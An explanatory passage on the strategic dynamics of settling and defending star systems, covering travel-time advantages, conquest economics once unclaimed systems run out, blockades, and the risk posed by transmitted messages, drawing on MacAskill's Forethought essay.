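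The defender would also have almost 38 years to prepare, since it would see the launch 4.2 years after it happened. If technology were still improving, the fleet would arrive with weapons 42 years out of date. This last advantage would disappear at technological maturity.

An attacker who only wanted to destroy a settlement would have a much easier job, because its weapons would not need to slow down. An object launched from ten light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about 37 days after the light from its launch. Defenders living in many small habitats could keep changing their orbits unpredictably so that nobody could aim at them years in advance, but those living on a planet could not move it out of the way. After killing the inhabitants, the attacker could send settlers to use the star's energy and whatever materials remained.

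An empire that had already grown much larger than its rivals could also combine the forces of many systems, so defence strong enough to stop equals from conquering each other might not stop it. Suppose an attacker must outspend a defender 100 to 1. A system that spent all its output on defence would be safe from any neighbour its own size. But an empire of 1,000 such systems could match that ratio with a tenth of its output, and each conquest would make it larger.

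MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. The way states first divide up space would therefore matter a great deal, whether they negotiated the division or raced for it. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest.

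The race to settle other star systems could be short. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. A brief lead in technology might decide who owns most of the galaxy for billions of years.

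### When empty space runs out

While unclaimed star systems remain, defence may not need to be very strong, because states could gain more by settling empty systems than by attacking occupied ones. Suppose a system is worth 100 units of resources. Settling an empty one takes 10 units, for a gain of 90. Attacking an occupied one takes 40 and succeeds half the time, for an average gain of 10.

Once every system has an owner, a state can either attack, for an average gain of 10, or do nothing. War becomes worthwhile even though the weapons haven't changed. For peace to last, the cost of attacking would have to be above 50, or the odds of success would have to be lower. Before, it was enough for attacking to cost more than settling an unclaimed system.

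Settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross the Milky Way, but states near the starting point would run out of empty systems nearby much sooner. After 10,000 years of spreading in all directions, settlers would occupy a sphere with a radius of 1,000 light-years. The next century would add only about 3% to its volume, nearly all of it far from the oldest states. To grow, those states would have to settle very distant systems, bargain with their neighbours or attack them.

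The expansion of space will eventually isolate groups of galaxies from each other, but gravity holds each group together, so rivals within a group won't be separated. The Milky Way and Andromeda are in the same group and together contain hundreds of billions of stars, so states there could go on fighting each other.

### What still crosses a strong border

A rival that can't invade can still cut off trade. The small state in the earlier example could survive losing almost half its output if an attacker had to outspend it 20 to 1. Suppose control costs it 30% of its output and a blockade takes away 40% of the rest, leaving 42 of the original 100. If it spends 5% of that on defence, it can hold off an attack of 42, but the rival has 50 to attack with. Raising its defence spending to 6% would make it safe again.

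Blockades do more harm when they cut off something a state can't produce, such as oil or advanced computer chips. A government could prepare by building its own factories or storing supplies, though this would make its economy poorer. Blockades should be much less effective against a star system with its own energy and minerals, particularly at technological maturity, when other states would have no new inventions to withhold.

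Trade can also change a society that faces no threat, because its government may want foreign medicine or machines. If that government fully controlled its society and kept foreign ideas out, trade would change how people worked much more easily than what they believed or who ruled them.

Ideas are easier to send than goods, and a radio message can cross interstellar space at the speed of light. Even a government that kept foreign messages from its citizens might need to study them itself to find out what its rivals were planning. Those messages could contain a computer virus or an argument that changed a ruler's mind. A ruler could safely avoid that risk by ignoring the messages only if its defences were nearly perfect and it had little reason to fear invasion.
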